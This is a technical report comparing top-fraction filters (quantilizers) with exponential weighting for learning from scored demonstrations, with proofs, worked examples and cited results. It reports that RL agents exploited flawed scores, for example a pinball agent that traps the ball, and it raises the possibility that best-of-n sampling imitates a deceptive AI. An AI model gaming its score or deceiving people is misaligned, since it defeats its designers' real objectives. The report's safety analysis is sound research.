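# Keeping only the top fraction of demonstrations versus weighting them exponentially

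## Demonstrations, scores and the two selection rules

Imitation learning trains a system to act by having it copy recorded behaviour, called demonstrations. These may show a person steering a robot arm or playing a video game, or a language model answering questions. Demonstrations vary in quality, and a system that copies them all equally will do about as well as the average demonstrator. When each demonstration has a score, the system can do better than that average by favouring those with higher scores.

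Two rules for favouring high-scoring demonstrations are common. A top-fraction filter keeps the best-scoring fraction q of the demonstrations, say the top 10%, gives them equal weight and drops the rest. Exponential weighting keeps every demonstration and weights each in proportion to the exponential of its score. The two rules can favour much the same behaviour when the scores are accurate. The choice matters more when some scores are wrong or leave out something people care about, because the rules differ in how far they let the system depart from what the demonstrators did.

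### What plain imitation learns

We treat the demonstrations as samples from a base distribution μ, the distribution of behaviour that produced them. If drivers at some junction turn left seven times in ten and right otherwise, μ assigns probability 0.7 to left and 0.3 to right. The learner is a policy π, which assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each situation s. The standard method, behaviour cloning, makes the recorded actions as probable as possible by choosing the policy that maximises the average of log π(a|s) over the data. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) describes this as maximum likelihood estimation of the dataset's actions.

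At the junction, a policy that turns left with probability p gets an average log-likelihood of 0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.7. This result does not depend on which turn was better. In general, given enough data and a flexible enough policy, maximising the log-likelihood reproduces μ, so the learned policy gets μ's average score. Real copies often score lower. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) note in *π*0.6*, a report on a robot-control model, that small errors compound over a long task and that imitation can at best match the performance in its data.

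Cloning only the best demonstrations helps more when the data are more mixed. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, tested cloning on nine sets of recordings from simulated walking and hopping robots. Plain cloning averaged 38.74 on the benchmark's normalised scale, while cloning only the top 10% of recordings averaged 78.22. The gain was small, from 53.91 to 60.76, when a single middling policy had produced all the data, and much larger, from 14.6 to 69.35, when the data came from many stages of a policy's training.

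### What the scores measure

The score, written r, is whatever number ranks or weights the demonstrations. Three quantities commonly fill the role. A reward is the number attached to a single step, such as −1 for every second a robot takes. A return is the sum of rewards from some point to the end of the episode, so a robot that needs 40 more seconds has a return of −40. (Many systems also discount later rewards.)

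The advantage of an action is how much better it is expected to do than the average action in the same situation. *Critic Regularized Regression* (Wang, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example. One arm of a slot machine pays 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the other always pays 0.9. Two thirds of the recorded pulls are of the first arm, so the average pull is worth about 0.63. The first arm therefore has an advantage of about −0.13 and the second about +0.27. Outside toy cases the advantage is unknown, so a second trained network, the critic, usually estimates it.

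An accurate score can still leave out a non-negative harm, called the unmeasured cost and written c. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) uses a pinball video game in which a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. If the score is the in-game points and the designer dislikes this trick, c is a fixed penalty for each moment the ball is trapped. Neither selection rule includes c, so any protection against it has to come from staying near μ.

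### One objective, two weights

Both rules change a single thing in behaviour cloning. They attach a weight w to each demonstration and maximise the average of w log π(a|s). A weight of 2 has the same effect as putting a second copy of the demonstration into the dataset, so the learned policy is now a reweighted version of μ:

π(a|s) is proportional to μ(a|s) × w(s, a).

At the junction, a weight of 3 on right turns and 1 on left turns raises the probability of turning right from 0.3 to 0.9/1.6, or about 0.56. Wang and colleagues wrote a family of methods in this form. A constant weight gives plain cloning. For the top-fraction filter, w is 1 inside the top fraction q and 0 outside it. For exponential weighting, w = exp(βr), where the inverse temperature β sets how sharply the rule favours high scores. This gives the exponential tilt of μ.

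Papers define β differently. Wang and colleagues write exp(A/β), as do Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, so their β is a temperature, and a larger value means milder selection. Grigsby and Qi (2021) write exp(βA) in *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, and this report uses their convention from here on.

The weights can be applied through sampling instead of in the training objective. Dividing each weight by the total gives a probability, and *Dataset Distillation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can draw demonstrations with those probabilities. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning entry in a robot garment-folding contest, applies exponential weights this way. Low-weight frames are almost never loaded, which saves the work of decoding their images.

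The AI safety literature uses the same filter in an agent called a quantilizer, which samples from the base distribution restricted to its top fraction q by expected utility. Carey builds one by ranking demonstrations on the available reward and cloning the top fraction. The clone only approximates the ideal quantilizer, since it learns from a finite sample of μ and fits that sample imperfectly.

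Both rules multiply μ by a weight, so behaviour with zero probability under μ keeps zero probability, though a trained network may still give it a small probability. The filter is optimal under a cap on the probability ratio to μ, and exponential weighting is optimal under a cap on the KL divergence from μ. The example below gives values for both measures of departure from μ.

### Five demonstrations

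Suppose five demonstrations of one task are equally likely under μ and have scores 1 to 5. The table gives each demonstration's share of the total weight.

| Score | Plain imitation | Top 40% filter | Exponential, β = 1 | Exponential, β = 1, top score raised to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
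| 5 (or 7) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.93 |

With the original scores, the average score is 3 under plain imitation, 4.5 under the filter and about 4.45 under exponential weighting. Three measures describe how the two selection rules reach similar averages in different ways.

The probability ratio is the new probability of a behaviour divided by its probability under μ. The filter gives each demonstration it keeps a ratio of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which is 1/q, while exponential weighting gives the best demonstration a ratio of about 3.2. The KL divergence is the average, under the new distribution, of the logarithm of that ratio. For the filter it is log 2.5, or about 0.92 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Effective sample size is the number of equally weighted demonstrations that would carry as much statistical information as the weighted set. It is usually calculated as the square of the summed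 weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which is exactly 2 for the filter and about 2.1 for exponential weighting.

If the top score increases from 5 to 7, the filter's weights stay the same, because the filter uses only ranks and the same two demonstrations still lead. Exponential weighting uses the magnitudes of the scores, so the top demonstration's share rises to 0.93 and the effective sample size falls to about 1.2.

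Selecting by rank has its own weakness at the cutoff. If the third of the original scores rises from 3 to 4.1, the filter drops the demonstration that scored 4 and gives its entire share to the third, whose weight jumps from 0 to 0.5. Under exponential weighting, the same change raises the third demonstration's weight from 0.09 to 0.22. So although a large error at the top doesn't change the filter's weights, a small error near the cutoff can move a demonstration from fully included to fully excluded.

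The settings q and β move each rule between plain imitation and copying only the best demonstration. At q = 1 the filter keeps everything, and at β = 0 every weight is exp(0) = 1, so both rules are plain imitation. Any q of 0.2 or less keeps only the best of the five demonstrations, and at β = 5 the best has more than 99% of the weight. When q doesn't correspond to a whole number of demonstrations, Carey's definition gives the borderline action whatever probability remains, so q = 0.5 would assign 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to the top three.

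Very large exponential weights can destabilize training, so Peng and colleagues cap them, and *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) sets the cap at 100. With a cap and advantages as the scores, raising β pushes the weights of all positive-advantage actions up to the cap and those of all negative-advantage actions towards zero. At the extreme, the weighting therefore becomes a filter that keeps all above-average actions, not just the best one. Grigsby and Qi observed their clipped weights approaching a filter at large β.

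Because exponential weighting uses the magnitudes of the scores, it also depends on their units. Adding a constant to every score changes neither rule, since the constant cancels when the exponential weights are normalised. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change what the filter keeps, but it has the same effect on exponential weighting as multiplying β by ten. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) cite ranking's insensitivity to scale as an advantage in *RAFT*, a method that fine-tunes language models on their own best-scoring answers. Grigsby and Qi had trouble with exponential weighting's sensitivity to scale. With one way of normalising the advantages, β = 3 gave a return of 3,622 on a simulated hopper and β = 10 gave 26, while on a simulated walker β = 3 gave 1,046 and β = 10 gave 4,509. They gave up on finding a good default and used a filter for the rest of their experiments.

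### Top fractions and fixed thresholds

Grigsby and Qi used a threshold filter rather than a top-fraction filter. It keeps every action whose score exceeds a fixed value, which they set at zero advantage, so the fraction kept depends on the data. In their runs, the critic typically gave negative advantages to more than half of the dataset, and sometimes to as much as 90%. The probability ratio is 10 if the threshold keeps a tenth of the data and 2 if it keeps half. A top-fraction filter fixes the fraction, and so the ratio, in advance, and the minimum score depends on the data instead. In *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022), keeping the top 90% of recordings set the minimum score at 0.909 for a reaching task, 0.774 for sliding and 0.787 for lifting.

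A threshold suits some scores better than a top fraction does. Omori and colleagues kept the top 10% of demonstrations where returns varied continuously. Where the only signal was success or failure, they kept all the successes, because keeping the top 10% would have meant choosing arbitrarily among identical scores.

A threshold set at a quantile of the data is a top-fraction rule, and recent robotics work routinely sets thresholds this way. Amin and colleagues choose a cutoff for each task so that about 30% of the demonstrations count as good during pre-training, and about 40% of the robot's own attempts during fine-tuning. For one laundry task, where good demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow robot, they lowered the share to 10%. *Value as Memory* (2026) recomputes the quantile for every round of data collection, and *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) puts the cutoff at the 70th percentile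 of the pooled data. These systems all train on the full data, with a good-or-not label as an extra input that is set to "good" at run time. Their results are therefore better evidence about where to set the cutoff than about whether to discard the data below it.

*PAVE* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested where to put the cut, again with labels, holding the critic's scores and the data fixed. Labelling the top 30% within each task as good gave 87.0% success on a simulated manipulation benchmark, against 84.2% for the top 20%, 84.5% for the top 40% and 83.5% for everything above zero advantage. *PAVE* uses 30% as its default but does not present it as a universal optimum. Cutting at zero advantage did worse than most of the fractions tried, although it looks like a natural choice.

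### Ranking across a dataset or within a situation

*Decision Transformer* (2021) ranks the whole dataset at once and keeps the top X% of time steps by the return of the episode they belong to. This works when every episode starts from a similar place. But if an easy starting position yields returns of 8, 9 and 10 and a hard one yields 1, 2 and 3, the top half of the dataset is all three easy episodes, including the worst of them, and the learner has nothing to copy from the hard position. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) accounts for this problem in its guarantee for the method, which requires a minimum share of the behaviour in every situation to reach the cutoff.

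One remedy is to rank within each situation. For each prompt, Dong and colleagues generate K answers and keep the best one, which amounts to q = 1/K. They considered pooling answers to different prompts, which uses fewer samples, but mostly avoided it because their reward model was trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Another remedy is to adjust the score and then rank globally. *BAIL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) trains a network to estimate the best return achievable from each situation, divides each actual return by that estimate, and keeps the 25% of the whole dataset with the highest ratios. Ranking by advantage works similarly. In the example above, subtracting each position's average turns both sets of returns into −1, 0 and 1, so the top third consists of the best episode from each position.

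Peng and colleagues found in their experiments with exponential weighting that subtracting each situation's average return was crucial. In principle the subtraction should make no difference, because it multiplies all the weights in a situation by the same factor, which cancels when the policy normalises its probabilities there. It probably matters in practice because one network of limited size has to handle all situations at once. With raw returns and β = 1, each easy episode in the example has about 1,100 times the weight of its counterpart from the hard position, so training would almost ignore the hard position.

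## The argument for a hard cutoff

The argument for a hard cutoff is that keeping only the top fraction q of demonstrations makes no behaviour more than 1/q times as probable as it was among the demonstrators. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this argument in a 2016 paper on quantilizers. The limit matters because the score used to rank demonstrations may leave something out. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper*, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

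Taylor assumes only that the unmeasured cost c is never negative and that its average under the base distribution μ is low. For example, human traders rarely crash the market, so a system that trades as they do will rarely crash it either. The designer doesn't need to know what the cost is or which actions incur it. This is realistic, since a designer who could describe the cost would include it in the score.

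### A limit on costs is a limit on ratios

With so little known about c, the most one can ask of a new policy π is that it never incurs much more of the cost than μ does. Taylor's requirement is that, for every non-negative cost function c,

average of c under π ≤ (1/q) × average of c under μ.

There are infinitely many possible cost functions, so nobody could check them one at a time. But the requirement is equivalent to a condition on probabilities alone. For every action a,

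π(a) ≤ μ(a)/q,

which means that no probability ratio exceeds 1/q.

Multiplying both sides of the second inequality by c(a) and summing over all actions turns the bound on ratios into a bound on average cost. The left side becomes the average cost under π, and the right side becomes 1/q times the average cost under μ. This step requires c to be non-negative, because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality.

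A policy that meets the requirement for every cost function must also meet the ratio condition. Suppose some action x breaks the ratio condition, so π(x) is greater than μ(x)/q. Take the cost function that equals 1 for x and 0 for every other action. Its average under a policy is the probability of x, which is π(x) under the new policy and μ(x) under the base distribution. The new policy's average cost is therefore more than 1/q times the base distribution's, which violates the requirement.

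The second half of the proof shows why the limit must hold for each action separately. Raising one action's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand adds less than 0.01 nats to the KL divergence, but that action may cause all the harm.

### Filling the top fraction

The remaining step is to find the policy with the highest average score when no ratio may exceed 1/q. This limit means that the probability of each action a can be at most μ(a)/q. If a policy gives some probability to one action while a higher-scoring action is still below its limit, moving a little probability from the first to the second raises the average score without exceeding any limit, so the original policy was not optimal.

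The best policy must therefore raise the highest-scoring action's probability to its ceiling, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The ceilings for any set of actions add up to 1/q times the set's probability under the base distribution μ, and they reach 1 exactly when that probability is q. So the best policy is the quantilizer, which gives the top fraction q a ratio of 1/q and everything else zero, except a borderline action, which gets any remaining probability.

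For example, on the five demonstrations from the previous section, exponential weighting with β = 1 gave the best demonstration a ratio of about 3.2 and produced an average score of 4.45. A filter with the same maximum ratio would average 4.64.

The proof also shows why a quantilizer picks at random. Always choosing the same good but unremarkable action, say the 50th best out of 1,000 equally likely ones, makes that action 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution, and it may be harmful. A random draw from the top 100 makes each action only 10 times as likely. Sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles makes each action about 11 times as likely and gives a lower average score than sampling from the whole top tenth. Skipping the highest scores therefore makes sense only for someone who knows that the harm is concentrated there, which Taylor's argument does not assume.

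MIRI contrasts the quantilizer with an agent that accepts any action above a fixed standard. Such an agent might build a second AI that maximises the score, since that would meet the standard very well. A quantilizer could do the same, but its probability of doing so is at most 1/q times the tiny probability under μ.

However, the guarantee only limits expected harm relative to μ. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes at most ten times the expected harm of μ, and one with q = 0.01 at most a hundred times. If the demonstrators cause a disaster once in a thousand attempts, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 could cause one in every hundred. The guarantee also weakens when the agent makes many decisions in a row.

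### The same optimum in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers arrived at the same rule while trying to keep training stable. Their algorithms improve a policy in repeated steps, and too large a step can ruin it. Trust Region Policy Optimization limits the KL divergence between each new policy and the previous one. Its widely used successor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), clips the probability ratio in the training objective, a method its designers found mainly by experiment.

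Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning*, make the limit on ratios an explicit constraint. They look for the policy with the highest expected advantage when every ratio to the previous policy must lie between a lower and an upper limit. In most cases the solution gives the upper ratio to every action whose advantage is above a threshold and the lower ratio to those below it. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the threshold is the median advantage, because the probability gained above it must equal the probability lost below it.

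If the ratio has a lower limit L and an upper limit H, the favoured share of the distribution is (1 − L)/(H − L). When L is zero, the top fraction 1/H gets a ratio of H and everything else gets a ratio of zero, which is Taylor's optimum with q = 1/H. If the previous policy is also uniform, this is the rule used in the cross-entropy method, an optimisation technique from the 1990s. That method scores a batch of random candidates, keeps the top percentage, refits its sampling distribution to them and repeats.

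A sharp threshold doesn't always exist, for instance when a single action straddles the cutoff. To get a formula that covers every case, Ao and colleagues add a regularizer, a penalty of strength λ that discourages ratios close to either limit. With a lower limit of zero, the ratio for an action with score r becomes

H / (1 + (H − 1) exp(−(r − m)/λ)),

where m takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ratio now climbs along an S-shaped curve from 0 to H. With H = 2.5 and λ = 0.5, the five demonstrations get shares of about 0.48, 0.36, 0.13, 0.02 and 0.003, from best to worst. The top-40% filter gives 0.5, 0.5 and then zeros. Under the smooth version, two demonstrations with nearly equal scores always get nearly equal weights, so a small error near the cutoff no longer moves a demonstration from fully in to fully out.

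As λ shrinks towards zero, this formula becomes a hard cutoff. If H instead grows without limit, it reduces to exp((r − m)/λ), which is exponential weighting with β = 1/λ. The two selection rules are therefore limits of the same formula. Between those limits, it gives a smooth threshold, with weights that grow roughly exponentially at low scores and level off at high ones.

In tests on simulated robots and Atari games, an algorithm built on the bounded-ratio solution generally matched or beat PPO. It scored 3,505 to PPO's 2,498 on the hopper, but 355 to PPO's 362 on a swimming robot. On a walking humanoid, smaller values of λ generally worked better, and very large ones prevented learning. These results favour limits on the ratio and fairly sharp thresholds. They are less informative about a filter that discards most of its data, because the algorithm kept the lower limit on the ratio well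 above zero.

Each round of this training also measures the ratio against the previous policy rather than the original demonstrators, so three rounds with a maximum ratio of 10 can make an action 1,000 times as likely as it was at the start. Taylor's guarantee at a given q therefore covers a single round of selection from the demonstrations, and each further round loosens it.

### When the guarantee fails

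Taylor's proof requires the missing part of the score to be a cost, c. Carey generalizes this by defining an action's true performance as its score plus an implicit reward, which can be positive or negative. Taylor's setting is the special case where the implicit reward is −c.

The demonstrations are "k-adequate" if the implicit reward averages at least −k under μ. This condition is based on the idea that a good teacher must demonstrate any requirement left out of the instructions. For example, a driving instructor who never mentions indicators should at least use them. Carey compares strategies by their worst-case performance over all implicit rewards that satisfy the condition.

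**Bounded above.** If the implicit reward can never exceed some value b, a filter guarantees an average performance of at least

(its average score) − k/q − b(1 − q)/q.

When b = 0, this is Taylor's bound, and the filter loses at most k/q to unmeasured costs. A positive b weakens the guarantee, because benefits in the discarded behaviour can offset costs in the kept behaviour. For example, with q = 0.1, k = 0.5 and b = 1, if the discarded 90% has an implicit reward of +1, the kept 10% can average −14 while μ as a whole averages −0.5. The formula gives the same loss, 5 + 9 = 14.

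No other policy with the same maximum ratio has a better worst case. A policy that puts any probability on behaviour absent from μ has no guarantee, because that behaviour could be arbitrarily harmful without changing μ's average. Carey points out that this rules out many methods that combine imitation with optimization. If actions vary continuously and a method chooses the single action with the best weighted sum of imitation and optimization scores, that action has zero probability under μ. Exponential weighting avoids this problem because it spreads probability over everything in μ.

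**Bounded only below.** Suppose instead that the implicit reward can never be worse than −b but could be arbitrarily good. Always taking the highest-scoring action guarantees the top score minus b, and plain imitation guarantees μ's average score minus k. No strategy can guarantee more than the better of these two figures. (Carey's theorem names the lower figure as the limit, but the proof supports only the higher one.)

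The filter does badly here because all the benefits could be in the behaviour it discards. The behaviour it keeps could then have an implicit reward of −b throughout, and the demonstrations would still be k-adequate. With the five demonstrations, b = 2 and k = 0.3, the top-40% filter guarantees 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. Imitation guarantees 3 − 0.3 = 2.7, and always choosing the best demonstration guarantees 5 − 2 = 3. The filter has the same worst-case loss of b as full optimization, but a lower score before that loss is subtracted.

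If the implicit reward has no limit in either direction, only plain imitation of μ has any guarantee. Every other policy makes some action more common than it was under μ and another less common. If the more common action does huge harm and the less common one has an offsetting benefit, μ's average stays the same, but the new policy's performance can be arbitrarily bad.

The case for the filter depends on whether the behaviour it discards could have large benefits that the score misses. In Carey's pinball game it can't, because the score omits only a penalty. But a company that ranked delivery drivers by speed might discard the ones who stop for pedestrians. MIRI also mentions that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low utility. The harms and benefits of such actions may cancel out under μ, but selection can keep the harms and lose the benefits.

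### Carey's experiments

Carey tested the filter in three simulated environments where the score differs from the true objective. The demonstrations were recordings of people playing.

| Environment | Score used for ranking | True performance | Recordings | Filter compared with plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | Rightward position at each step | −1 per step taken | 901 | Somewhat worse |
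| Hopper: a one-legged robot | Average forward lean | 1 per step plus distance travelled | 3,835 | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
| Video Pinball | In-game points | Points minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 | Somewhat worse |

Carey also trained a reinforcement learning agent on each flawed score, and all three agents exploited the flaws. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball between the bumpers. The filters had better true performance than these agents in every environment, although Carey's theorems did not guarantee this.

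The results against plain imitation were mixed, as the table shows. According to the abstract, quantilization outperformed the baselines on these tasks, but the detailed results support that only for the reinforcement learning agents and for one setting on the hopper. The paper is also inconsistent about the settings. It describes the method with values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but the plotted results are for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each.

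The results across the three environments don't match the theory either. The filter should have done best on pinball, the only one where the implicit reward is bounded above, but it did best on the hopper. Carey's explanation is that the recordings with the most forward lean were also better by the true measure, so the flawed score happened to be a good guide.

The amount of data may matter too. At q = 0.01, the filter keeps about 38 hopper recordings but only about 9 from Mountain Car and 4 from pinball. A network trained on four games of pinball may be far from the ideal quantilizer that the guarantee applies to. On pinball, lowering q produced no clear trend even in the score used by the filter. The experiments are therefore good evidence that filtered imitation is less prone to exploit a flawed score than full optimization is, but weak evidence that it improves on imitating all the demonstrations.

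### Does equal weighting waste information?

A filter gives the best and worst demonstrations it keeps the same weight, even though their scores differ. Under Taylor's assumptions this is unavoidable, because every kept action already has the most weight that the limit on ratios allows. Giving the best action more would break that limit and expose the policy to a cost concentrated on that action. Someone who wants to rely more on the scores can lower q, which raises the maximum weight for each action that remains. This argument is weaker when designers know something about the cost, such as that it is unlikely to fall on a particular action.

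Keeping the top percentage also causes a problem when scores are noisy. Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013) showed in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* that it then optimises a quantile of the score rather than the expected score, so it favours options that occasionally do very well.

For example, with the slot machine from the previous section, two thirds of the recorded pulls were of the arm that pays 0 or 1 with equal chance, so the top third by payout consists entirely of that arm's wins. A policy cloned from those wins would always pull that arm and average 0.5, even though another arm always pays 0.9.

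Goschin and colleagues offer a variant, Proportional CE, that optimises the expected value and can improve the solutions found. Another remedy is to rank actions by their estimated expected score, as Taylor's definition requires. The top third is then exactly the pulls of the arm that always pays 0.9. So the objection applies to filters that rank by raw outcomes, and much less to those that use a good critic. (Exponential weighting of raw payouts makes the same mistake once β exceeds about 7.)

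### Is the choice of q arbitrary?

The proof doesn't determine whether to keep the top 30% or the top 1%. But if the unmeasured cost averages at most k under μ, Carey's bound supports choosing the q that maximizes the filter's average score minus k/q. The better the demonstrators are at avoiding unmeasured costs, the more selective the filter can be. For the five demonstrations, keeping the top 40% is best when k = 0.3, with a guaranteed performance of 3.75. The best choice is to keep the top 60% when k = 1 and to keep everything when k = 3.

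In practice k is usually unknown, because it is the average of a cost nobody has measured. But q still has a concrete meaning, since 1/q is the largest multiple of the demonstrators' unmeasured cost that the designer will accept. Choosing that multiple is a judgement about risk that doesn't depend on the units of the score.

### Does a quantilizer add much to imitation?

Adam Jermyn raises a more basic doubt in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, arguing that a quantilizer built from a generative model gains little over the model itself, because whatever makes the quantilizer more powerful also makes it more dangerous. A natural way to build such a quantilizer today is to train a generative model on human behaviour, such as a language model on human text, prompt it to act as a good person trying to accomplish the task, then draw many samples and return the best.

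A system that draws one sample is about as capable and about as safe as the people it imitates, but when it picks the best of many, it starts to return outputs that are rare under the base distribution. Some of these may come from imitating an exceptionally able biologist on an exceptionally good day, but others could come from imitating something that isn't human, such as a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. Taking the best of 1,000 samples also requires 1,000 times as much compute and provides only about ten bits of selection, and Jermyn suspects that a bigger model would be a better use of that compute.

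Prompting can weaken the guarantee before any ranking. In *RyanCarey's Shortform*, a page of brief notes, RyanCarey (2021), the researcher behind the experiments above, points out that a prompted language model is a kind of quantilizer, with q equal to the probability that a human would have written the prompt. If that probability is one in a million, the output's expected cost could be up to a million times that of the base distribution.

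A reply beneath Jermyn's post accepts much of this but disputes the comparison with generative models. It argues that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that maximise a score, not safer than generative models, and only where the training distribution is safe and the task needs only mild selection. It also suggests avoiding the extra computation by training a second model on the filtered outputs. Filtered imitation already works this way, ranking recorded demonstrations once and then training on those it keeps, so Jermyn's complaint about computation barely applies to it.

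The complaint about power is harder to answer, because the limit on ratios applies to successes as well as harms. If demonstrators solve a problem once in a million attempts, a model trained with a q = 0.01 filter will solve it at most once in ten thousand. Another reader proposed getting around this by using the model's outputs as new training data, so that the baseline gradually improves. Jermyn objected that there could well be a continuous path from a typical human to a very dangerous model. A hard cutoff is therefore most useful for tasks that the better demonstrators already do well, such as folding laundry or driving.

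## The argument for exponential weighting

Exponential weighting gives the policy with the highest average score of all policies at a given KL divergence from the demonstrators. Several robot-learning methods and the standard ways of training language models on human preferences are based on this result.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Suppose a designer wants a high average score but charges the policy 1/β points for each nat of KL divergence from the base distribution μ. The policy π should then maximise

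(average of r under π) − (1/β) × KL(π‖μ),

where KL(π‖μ) is the average of log(π(a)/μ(a)) under π. A small β makes departure from μ expensive and a large β makes it cheap. The best policy is the exponential tilt,

π*(a) = μ(a) exp(βr(a)) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(βr) under μ and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The proof needs only some rearranging. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for the score gives

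r(a) = (1/β) log Z + (1/β) log(π*(a)/μ(a)).

When this expression replaces r in the objective, the terms in μ cancel and leave

(1/β) log Z − (1/β) × KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is a penalty for differing from π*, measured by a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. (This follows from applying log x ≤ x − 1 to π*/π.) So π* is the only best policy, and its value is (1/β) log E[exp(βr)], where E is the average under μ.

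For the five demonstrations with scores 1 to 5 and β = 1, the optimal value is about 3.84:

| Policy | Average score | KL divergence from μ | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Top 40% filter | 4.5 | 0.92 | 3.58 |
| Exponential weighting, β = 1 | 4.45 | 0.61 | 3.84 |
| Always the best demonstration | 5 | 1.61 | 3.39 |

The filter has a slightly higher average score than exponential weighting, but its larger KL penalty leaves it 0.26 lower on the objective. This shortfall is exactly the filter's KL divergence from the tilt, as the rewritten objective implies.

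### The highest score for a given divergence

The tilt is also optimal under a fixed limit on KL divergence. If some policy had a higher average score than the tilt and no more KL divergence from μ, its penalty would be no larger, so its score minus penalty would exceed the tilt's, which contradicts the proof. By the same reasoning, no policy with the tilt's average score can be closer to μ in KL divergence.

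To apply a limit, a designer raises β until exponential weighting reaches it. The top-40% filter averages 4.5 at 0.92 nats. Exponential weighting reaches the same 0.92 nats at a β of about 1.47 and averages 4.71.

As β rises, the weighted average score increases at a rate equal to the variance of the scores under the current weights. Starting from plain imitation, the same small β therefore raises the average more when the demonstrations' scores vary more. If every demonstration has the same score, changing β has no effect on the average.

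### From the formula to a training method

A network still has to learn π* without direct samples from it, and usually with only demonstrations from μ, not the probabilities μ assigns. The usual solution is to minimise KL(π*‖π), which reverses the order of the distributions in the proof. This is equivalent to maximising the average of log π(a) under π*. That average equals the average under μ with each demonstration weighted by exp(βr)/Z, so the method becomes behaviour cloning with exponential weights.

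*AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) points out that the original order would require a separate model of the demonstrators' behaviour. In its tests on a simulated cheetah, such models fitted the data less well as the robot collected new experience, which made methods that relied on them too cautious.

The order of the arguments in the KL divergence makes no difference if the network can represent π* exactly. If it can't, minimising KL(π*‖π) pushes the network to give some probability to every action π* might take, even when that means also giving probability to poor actions in between. The optimality proof applies to π*, so a network fitted to a finite set of demonstrations only approximates the optimum.

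### Reward-weighted regression and MARWIL

Exponential weights first came into robot learning through an argument that didn't involve KL divergence. In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) wanted a robot arm to learn which motor commands would make its hand follow a path. An arm with spare joints can follow the same path in infinitely many ways, so they also penalised effort.

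Their method treats rewards as if they were probabilities, which requires positive numbers, so it converts each cost into τ exp(−τ × cost). It then alternates between weighting the recorded commands by these numbers and refitting the policy to the weighted commands. This is a form of expectation-maximisation, which repeatedly raises a lower bound on a quantity that is hard to maximise directly. For a fixed τ, the lower bound equals τ times the KL-penalised objective above, plus a constant, with τ as β and the negative of the cost as the score. The two derivations therefore give the same weights.

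Peters and Schaal also adapt τ after each round, setting it to 1 divided by the weighted average cost, so selection becomes sharper as the policy improves. In a small one-dimensional example, this made learning about four times as fast. After about two hours of training, a simulated three-joint arm used almost the same commands as the analytically optimal controller. A seven-joint arm tracked its path nearly as well after six hours, but its commands were further from the optimum.

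Wang, Xiong and colleagues applied exponential weights to fixed records of past behaviour in *Exponentially Weighted Imitation Learning for Batched Historical Data* (2018). They had human replays of a multiplayer battle game, but no accurate simulator and no knowledge of the probabilities with which the players chose their actions. Their method, MARWIL, weights each recorded action by exp(βA), where A is its estimated advantage. It doesn't need to know the players' policy μ, because the recorded actions are already samples from it. MARWIL also divides the advantages by a running estimate of their typical size, so a given β has roughly the same effect in different tasks.

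In a car-racing simulator, plain imitation earned 2,710 points per episode. MARWIL, which weights actions exponentially, earned 5,583 at β = 0.25 and 9,492 at β = 1. A policy-gradient method that weights actions by βA + 1 earned more than MARWIL at β = 0.25 (6,396) but less at β = 1 (7,152).

Wang, Xiong and colleagues also proved that, with exact advantages, the reweighted policy is at least as good as the original in every situation. Their proof covers any weight that rises with the advantage, and the same reasoning extends to a filter that keeps the best actions in each situation, so this guarantee isn't a reason to prefer exponential weighting.

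### Advantage-weighted regression, step by step

Peng and colleagues derived advantage-weighted regression (AWR) from the KL-limited problem. Each round of AWR has five steps, illustrated here with three recorded actions from one situation, with returns of 5, 6 and 7.

1. **Collect data.** The current policy acts for a while, and its episodes join a store of earlier ones. When learning from fixed demonstrations, the dataset is the store and this step drops out.
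2. **Estimate a value function.** A network learns to predict the average return from each situation, by minimising its squared error. In the example it predicts 6.
3. **Compute advantages.** Subtracting the prediction from each return gives −1, 0 and 1.
4. **Compute weights.** With β = 1, the weights exp(βA) are 0.37, 1 and 2.72.
5. **Fit the policy.** A second network maximises the weighted average of log π(a|s). If it fits the example perfectly, it chooses the three actions with probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

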